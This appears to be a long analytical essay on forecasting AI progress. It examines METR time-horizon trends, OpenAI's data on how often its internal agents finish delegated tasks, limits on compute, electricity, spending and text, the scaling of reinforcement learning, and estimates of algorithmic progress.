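An AI that can usually finish a seven-week project would be very useful, but one that can usually finish a 16-month project might carry out much of a research programme by itself. The seven-week and 16-month forecasts both assume steady exponential growth, and differ only in the years and tasks used to estimate the rate.

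*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests a different source of error. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, even when few people attempted the task or nobody succeeded. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. When ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in these times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

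This result is fairly reassuring for long forecasts, because an error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would shift a forecast based on a 3.6-month doubling time by about four months in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones, and true horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

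But the reanalysis kept METR's choice of tasks, which also affects the trend. When METR moved from the original set to the revised one, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. On a separate machine-learning benchmark, *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a similar doubling time of 4.8 months but put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate. Its figures for how long the tasks would take people came from a language model.

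A doubling of a model's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated their progress in those years. This can't explain the rapid growth since then, because the leading models' horizons were already above 30 minutes.

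### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

Even a reliable time horizon on METR's tasks might not carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) offers a test of this. The company studied how its own researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It estimated how long each delegated task would have taken a person and whether the agent had finished it without human help.

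Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI still criticised the agents' judgement, much as METR's results would suggest. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

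In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do. At a success rate of 80%, he put the best models' horizon in September at 26.7 hours on the benchmark scale. That is 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier, and that the gap is widening.

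He converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, so his benchmark figure is not a METR measurement. METR's own 27-hour horizon is for a 50% success rate. If β were 1, the horizon at 80% would be just under seven hours, about 34 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

A rough calculation also suggests that the choice of success rate matters a lot. The last two rows below come from fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, whose typical lengths are 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

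| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data and are very approximate, although the October figure is close to Naam's. They barely changed in seven months. The same data imply that the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, slower than METR's latest estimate but faster than its long-run trend. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. The 80% figure matters more for leaving an agent unsupervised, but a researcher who can check the results and discard failures may get more use from the 50% figure.

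Naam also responds to critics who suggest that some of the delegated tasks are impossible or that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Impossible tasks would especially lower the 80% horizon. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as set, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The claim about Anthropic is hard to check because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

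At 50% success, METR's 27-hour horizon is still about 12 times the one implied by OpenAI's data. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon for work inside OpenAI would trail METR's by about 13 months. If the horizon for OpenAI's work doubles only every five months, the delay will keep growing, but two measurements on a changing mix of tasks are too few to establish that rate.

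## How long can compute, data and spending keep growing?

METR's trend covers years when developers trained each generation of models with several times more compute than the last. Progress could slow because the supply of chips, electricity, money or text stops growing as fast, or because each addition of compute or data improves models less than before. Critics and enthusiasts often treat these two possibilities as one, but assessing them requires different evidence. Shortages depend on factories, power stations and budgets, which people can study without a theory of deep learning.

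A shortage that slows compute growth could easily be mistaken for falling returns to compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, a fivefold increase in compute removes about 25% of the loss that more scale could still remove, while a 1.5-fold increase removes about 7%. If compute growth slowed from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year, loss would therefore fall much more slowly each year, even though a given multiple of compute would be just as useful as before.

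### Compute and chips

The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), except the one for the total stock of chips, which is an estimate from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| Computing power of all AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× |
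| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |

The growth in cost and in chip performance accounts for the growth in training runs, since 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2. But training runs have grown twice as fast as chip sales, so they take up a rising share of the world's chips. The world's stock of chips can't keep growing 3.3-fold a year if sales grow only 2.5-fold, because new chips soon make up most of the stock, and its growth rate then falls towards that of sales. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

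Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the industry's.

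A single training run still needs much less computing power than a developer owns or rents. The largest published estimate for a run, according to Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and at 30% of that rate OpenAI's chips could have done Astra's training in about three weeks. In practice, OpenAI uses most of its chips to serve users or run experiments. It could therefore make its biggest run several times bigger without buying more chips, but it would have to give up some of that other work.

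Longer training runs have also contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow roughly threefold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

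The largest training runs with published estimates already seem to be growing more slowly than the trend of fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. Astra used less than twice as many 14 months later, while the trend would have meant 6.5 times as many. But about half of notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no published estimate, so there may be a larger run that isn't counted here.

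In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would be feasible by 2030. To reach that size by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from Astra's level. That is slower than the long-run trend but much faster than the growth from Grok 4 to Astra.

### Electricity

OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its computing power grew faster than its power capacity because leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

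OpenAI's capacity cannot keep tripling every year for long. Five more years of tripling would bring it to about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States. The company already plans slower growth. It expected to have capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, which would mean growth of about 2.5-fold a year if the figure is 12 gigawatts.

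The next two years are easier to predict than the rest of the decade because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At the same pace, the largest site would have the equivalent of about 6 million by January 2028, but Meta's planned Hyperion site should have only 3.7 million by then. Another site could overtake Hyperion, and developers can also spread one training run over several sites.

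Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year until about 2030. It was much less sure about later years, when a single run could need more power than the largest generating plants produce. Politics may slow data centre construction sooner. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). Developers can respond to local votes by building in another town or country, so these votes are more likely to delay construction and raise its cost than to cap the national total.

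### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, an increase of as much as 80%, according to figures published by Tom's Hardware and Fortune. Three more years of 80% growth would bring their annual spending to about $4.3 trillion in 2029.

| Year | Capital spending by the four firms |
|---|---|
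| 2026 | $740 billion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.4 trillion |

The US economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year. If it grew by 5% a year in cash terms, the four firms would be spending about 11% or 12% of US output in 2029. All private investment in the United States, including housing, is usually less than a fifth of output. After two more years of such growth, the firms would be spending about $14 trillion a year. The firms spend some of this money abroad or on things other than AI, but excluding it would hardly change when the growth becomes impossible to sustain.

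The firms may run short of cash before the economy runs short of resources. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page showed that capital spending by these four and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth then depends on lenders, investors or much higher revenue. Anthropic's annual rate of revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But the Stanford study that Constantin covers found no sign of an economic effect in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way".

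Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the developers' share of chips. Once the developers can no longer increase that share, quadrupling their compute every year would require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

This arithmetic is the nearest thing to a derived limit in the debate, and it does not require a theory of deep learning. It therefore weakens the claim that, without such a theory, no one can work out when improvement will end. But the limit depends on the size of the economy, and someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2029 can accept the arithmetic and reply that the economy will be much larger. The limit also applies to how fast compute can grow, not to what models can do. If spending on training stopped rising, better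 chips would still enlarge the runs by about 49% a year, so a tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of 17 months.

### Human-written text

The supply of good text grows far more slowly than the supply of chips. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI projected that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. According to Longterm Wiki, that stock is about 300 trillion tokens.

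A rough calculation shows where such dates come from. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and the Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 tokens per parameter.

1. A run of Astra's size would then use about 56 trillion tokens to train 2.8 trillion parameters.
2. A run that used all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ calculations, 29 times as many as Astra.
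3. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers reach that size in late 2028. If it grows threefold, they reach it about a year later.

Both dates fall inside the projected range, but neither is certain. Developers often train smaller models on more text than the rule suggests because small models are cheaper to run, which would use up the stock of text sooner. They can also repeat good text, which would make the stock last longer. Under the same rule, the training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion tokens, so it would depend on repeated or synthetic data even if enough chips and power were available.

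Synthetic data, text that models write for other models to learn from, is the usual answer to the data shortage. *AI Summer, Data Winter*, from Data Stewards, reports that Stanford's AI Index editors have expressed doubts about it. It works for some purposes. Nvidia and Microsoft trained reasoning models partly on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and the models did well on benchmarks. But they learned from models that could already reason, so their success is better evidence that synthetic data can pass an existing ability to other models than that it can create a new one.

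Reinforcement learning offers a way around a shortage of text in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens of its own attempts during reinforcement learning. Hard, varied problems with checkable answers then become the scarce material, and nobody has published a count of them comparable to the estimate of 300 trillion tokens for text. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026 than before, so a shortage of text has not yet stopped progress even in pretraining, which depends on text the most.

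### Why reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost

The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow much faster than fivefold a year because it started from almost nothing. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as it had for o1 only four months earlier. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord explains why this added little to total training compute. He supposes that o1's reinforcement learning took about 1% as much compute as its pretraining. The table extends his example.

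| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total if reinforcement learning grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8× |
| 100% | 2 | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9.2× |

While reinforcement learning uses far less compute than pretraining, a tenfold increase in it adds little to the total. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and after that reinforcement learning can grow hardly any faster than the total. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted in 2025 that reinforcement learning would reach this limit within perhaps a year if the early pace continued, and that its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as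 much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Ord notes that on a mathematics competition test, giving a model 100 times as much compute to think about its answers raised scores from about 20% to 80%, while getting the same gain from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training. He estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase in this training. In November 2025, he expected one or two more jumps from reinforcement learning, after which further gains from it would no longer be cheap.

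Ord's slopes come from a handful of OpenAI's charts, and the millionfold figure is the product of several rough estimates. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, accepts much of his framing but objects that the data are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Better data are scarce. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time for the first large systematic study of how reinforcement learning scales. They noted at the outset that the field had no forecasting methods comparable to those for pretraining.

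The share argument has at least produced a testable forecast. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributed the recent speed of METR's trend to the growth of reinforcement learning. Its best guess was that doubling times would start to lengthen in 2026 and return to seven months in 2027. In November 2026 METR found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared. The forecast for 2027 could still prove correct. Even if it is wrong, the share argument's arithmetic could be right, because faster gains in pretraining or better methods could have made up for a weaker contribution from reinforcement learning.

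### Repeated efficiency doublings

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that scaling can continue only if developers keep finding ways to get more from each unit of energy. The argument starts from the Chinchilla formula. When developers divide compute in the best way between parameters and tokens, the formula reduces to:

L = E + K / C^κ, with κ = αβ / (α + β)

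Here C is compute, K is a constant, and the other symbols are those of the Chinchilla formula.

Lu interprets C as "logical compute", the work that a plain version of the model would require, regardless of any shortcuts engineers take. The energy needed is C divided by efficiency, so a developer with a fixed supply of energy can increase C only by improving efficiency or waiting longer. Efficiency here includes the effects of the chips, the number format, the network design and the software that keeps the chips busy.

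Halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1/κ) times as much compute. With energy fixed, efficiency must double 1/κ times. Researchers have not settled the value of κ, and the compute needed depends heavily on it. The refitted Chinchilla constants give a κ of about 0.18, so each halving takes between five and six doublings, or about 50 times the compute. Lu's illustration uses a κ of 0.063, so each halving takes 16 doublings, or about 60,000 times the compute.

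Lu then calculates how much compute a developer accumulates from the same yearly supply of energy. The results after ten years, assuming the developer starts with one year's worth and κ is 0.18, are as follows.

| Efficiency doublings per year | Total compute | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11× | 65% |
| 0.5 | 90× | 45% |
| 0.75 | about 350× | 35% |

The rate of 0.75 doublings a year matches an estimate that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Lu also mentions that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in two years, or about four doublings a year, but acknowledges that the two figures aren't comparable. The second figure measures how much cheaper it became to match an existing level of ability. Those savings may be much less help to a developer who wants to reach a new level.

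"Required" is too strong a word for the recent past. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year while chips have improved by about half each year, so developers have relied more on money than on hardware efficiency. Lu's argument becomes more persuasive once spending can't keep multiplying. Efficiency doublings would then have to take over, but Lu gives no reason to expect that engineers will keep delivering them. Lu compares the doublings to Moore's law, but acknowledges that the chip industry had a common timetable that AI lacks.

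### Have the returns fallen?

The claim that scaling was failing is at least two years old. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters in 2024 that the gains from larger pretraining had levelled off. Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* replied that pretraining was only one stage, and that letting models think for longer had provided another way to improve them. Grok 4 gave the sceptics some support. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blamed xAI's methods instead of scale itself, and one model's results aren't enough to tell which was responsible.

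Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes an assessment every five years, has made the most prominent recent statement on this question. Its 2026 panel, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, credits scaling with the main advances since 2021 and finds that it is now "running into data and compute constraints". *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists this as the first of the panel's twelve conclusions. The panel is mainly concerned about inputs, because new high-quality data are scarce and compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects progress to come instead from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, and its last conclusion is that if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. This is more optimistic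 than Constantin's headline about scaling running out of road, which makes the assessment sound like a forecast of stagnation.

Results from the same month show no general fall in returns. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's capability index, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. In February, Bengio and colleagues also found that more compute for initial training was still improving models. These gains can continue even if the AI100 panel is right about the shortages, because shortages first affect developers through higher prices.

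The index has risen by about 14 points a year while training compute grew about fivefold a year. Better chips alone would allow compute to grow 1.49-fold a year. If compute were the only cause of the index's rise, that slower growth would reduce the rise to between three and four points a year. The real drop would probably be smaller, because methods also improved over the same period, though nobody has cleanly separated their contribution from that of compute. For example, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that the jump from GPT-4o to o1 did not take a lot more training compute.

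## Can the next breakthroughs be foreseen?

New methods could let models keep improving even if spending levels off. A long-range forecast therefore depends on assumptions about discoveries that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that predicting such discoveries is logically impossible.

### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), an attack on theories such as Marxism that claim to predict the future from laws of history. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, a blog post, quotes his summary, which begins as follows.

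1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the second step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could have fully described the transformer in 2015 would have invented it two years early. Popper also thought he could prove the step formally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the proof relies on the claim that no predictor, human or otherwise, can scientifically predict its own future results. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the conclusion with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to cause mass starvation but could not have known what people would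 later learn about producing food.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, nobody has it now, but logic does not show how much of it there will be. The article mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. Popper accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

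So the argument still allows forecasts of how often breakthroughs will come, where they will come and what they will do, though it rules out a detailed description of the next one. The editor of a mathematics journal can estimate how many new theorems will arrive next year without knowing any of them. Similarly, a new method that halved the compute needed to reach any given loss would help a developer as much as doubling its compute, whatever the method was.

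The blog post applies Popper's argument to AI. It says climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which can stop. It also reports a reply from the researcher Max Daniel, who points out that future technology is unpredictable in Popper's sense too, yet people still plan for climate change. Climate scientists handle this by making separate forecasts for different levels of emissions. AI forecasters can do the same for different levels of compute, but they have to use fitted curves instead of physics.

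### Three breakthroughs and who expected them

In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%. An error meant the true label was not among the program's five guesses. The previous two winners had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. If the error rate had kept falling at that pace, nobody would have matched AlexNet until 2016.

AlexNet was based on an old idea. Yann LeCun had trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, and a few researchers continued to believe in them for two decades while most of the field preferred other methods. In 2011 a Swiss team won a traffic-sign contest with a convolutional network that made fewer errors than people did, so specialists had about a year's warning. But experts had disagreed about the longer term. In 1995 the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik and his colleague Larry Jackel made two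 bets about neural networks, and each man lost his own. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody sensible would use networks like those of the time, and Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why large networks worked so well.

The transformer came three years after its main ingredient, attention. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to translation programs, which lets a network give more weight to some words of a sentence than to others. Those programs still read the sentence one word at a time. In 2017 eight researchers at Google kept attention but removed the word-by-word reading, so that chips could process a whole training sentence at once. They tested the design on translation and grammatical parsing and planned to try it on images, audio and video, but their paper did not forecast general-purpose chatbots. *Algorithmic progress in language models*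 (2024) later estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, in September 2024, but the direction of the research had been public for more than a year. In 2022, researchers showed that language models solve more problems when they write out their steps, and trained a model on its own reasoning whenever it reached the right answer. In mid-2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company was combining language models with techniques from its Go-playing program AlphaGo. Noam Brown, who had built poker-playing programs, joined OpenAI at about the same time and said he would try to make such methods general.

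Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) suggests that the method began to work once pretrained models were good enough to succeed occasionally, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. The effects were large. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, and that for 18 months all its gains came from training done after pretraining.

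Someone had identified the right area before each breakthrough, but hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Researchers also had high hopes for neural Turing machines, which gave networks an external memory in 2014, and for capsule networks in 2017, but neither replaced the standard designs. The timing of the breakthroughs depended heavily on conditions other than the idea. AlexNet needed a large labelled dataset and fast graphics chips, and o1 needed a strong pretrained model. A forecaster could have watched for those conditions without being able to invent either system.

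### How much have better methods contributed?

Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for improvements in methods, and often in data, that reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. If an old method needs 30 units of compute to reach a certain score and a new one needs 10, the gain is threefold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

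Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to make such estimates. One is to pick a score and track the smallest training run that reaches it each year. This often leaves only a few models to compare, and has produced figures as implausible as 30,000-fold a year. The other is to fit a statistical model of compute, capability and release date to many AI models. The 2024 study did this, but it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

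In the post, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Over five years, a constant twofold annual gain would compound to 32-fold, and a constant 50-fold annual gain to about 300 million-fold. The range is so wide that even the past rate of discovery is a weak basis for a long forecast.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for differences between developers when they compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Improvements shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, about 3.5-fold a year. Yet they attributed 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in their data.

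That growth figure compares Meta's Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 and leaves out GPT-4, which was available before Llama 2 and was much stronger. At the usual rate of fivefold a year, compute would have grown only about 13-fold between the releases of Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. If compute at the frontier grew by about that much, a 7.5-fold gain from better methods would matter almost as much as the growth in compute.

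Better data may account for more of the gains than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Switching from the oldest text collection to the newest improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They estimate the combined gain at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, far less than the roughly 44-fold gain obtained by multiplying the two. Forecasters who multiply separately measured improvements can therefore greatly overstate the total.

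Patel and Han tested only small models, which may benefit most from better text because they have little capacity to waste on bad examples. They also note that many changes to model design were valuable because they kept very large training runs from breaking down. Measuring the compute saved in small runs doesn't capture that benefit.

### Why small experiments can miss large gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half the compute. All the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer, together gave only a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the recurrent network commonly used for language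 research before 2017. Even with generous allowances for data and other changes they did not test, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

They then asked whether the gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. But when they removed most of the improvements made to transformers since 2017, the slope of the transformer's loss curve hardly changed.

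Extending these curves to a typical large training run of 2023 gave the following gains over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's 2020 rule | 352× |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 88% share from the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply.

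A gain that grows with scale is easy to overlook in small tests. Suppose method A is twice as efficient as the existing method at every scale. Method B is only half as efficient as the existing method in a small test, but its relative efficiency rises tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute. A would be four times as efficient as B in the small test, so a laboratory that tested only small models would discard B. With 10,000 times the compute, however, B would be five times as efficient as the existing method and two and a half times as efficient as A.

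*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests Canon layers, which pass information between neighbouring tokens. An earlier comparison, using models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of real text, had found no clear benefit. With at least ten times as many tokens and a better text collection, transformers with Canon layers performed better in every matched comparison. The researchers could not tell whether the extra tokens or the better text made the difference. But they had predicted the benefit from experiments on artificial tasks, which suggests that researchers can sometimes use well-designed small tests to foresee improvements that ordinary small tests miss.

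If most of the gain comes from two changes, the smooth trend in algorithmic progress is partly an illusion. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The comparison with the LSTM shows progress every year even if nobody invents anything, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Algorithmic progress could therefore slow down when growth in compute does.

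Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM run used fewer than 10¹⁷ calculations, so the 352-fold figure is extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds the general idea plausible but doesn't want to rely too much on one study, and notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Even if the exact figures are wrong, a developer that can run only small experiments is less able to predict what will work next.

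### Successive S-curves or a steady supply?

Many technologies improve in an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. If AI progress is a series of S-curves, its record shows only that a new method has arrived each time an old one neared its limit. Extending the overall trend therefore means predicting that the next method will also arrive in time.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes such limits for the engineering that makes training cheaper. For example, a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, and a number can't take up less than one bit. The post, whose author admits to having no experience training language models, estimates that better learning algorithms have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since the transformer, not counting better data and reinforcement learning.

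People who trust the trend reply that improvements arrive so often that their total is smooth. The same post quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in 2025 that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about twofold and occasionally about tenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, also attributes most efficiency gains to many incremental changes.

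Forecasters can rely much more on progress that comes from many small improvements than on progress that depends on one big idea. Suppose a developer needs a tenfold gain over five years. If the gain comes from about 50 independent improvements of 5% each, the number of improvements will usually vary by about seven in either direction, and the total gain will probably be between sevenfold and 14-fold. If it depends on a single tenfold idea, and such ideas turn up once every five years on average, there is a 37% chance that none will turn up in that time.

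Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that progress up to 2023 was closer to the second kind, since two changes produced most of the gain. But their estimate still falls short of the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5, and many small improvements, including some that companies kept secret, could explain the difference. Their results also show that total progress can be smooth without a steady supply of ideas, as long as compute keeps growing, so we can't tell which side is right from the smoothness of the record.

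A new method can also speed up progress beyond the trend, as reasoning models did on Epoch AI's capability index. A forecaster who assumed either a plateau or a smooth replacement of one method by another would have missed the acceleration.

### What experts think is missing

One way to look for the next breakthrough is to ask what current systems can't do. In interviews in 2019 and early 2020, 25 experts in AI, neuroscience, philosophy and related fields named 40 limitations of deep learning, from poor grammar to a lack of long-term planning. They disagreed most about whether networks could form abstract concepts, generalise, build causal models, learn to plan and learn by acting on the world. Optimists thought scale and gradual improvements might be enough, while pessimists thought essential insights were missing.

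Several of these gaps have narrowed. Language models now write grammatically. Planning has improved too, judging by METR's time horizons, which have grown from minutes to more than a day of human work. Genewein and colleagues cite recent examples of AI work, including moving a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and constructing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Such a proof is hard to reconcile with the view that networks cannot handle abstract concepts.

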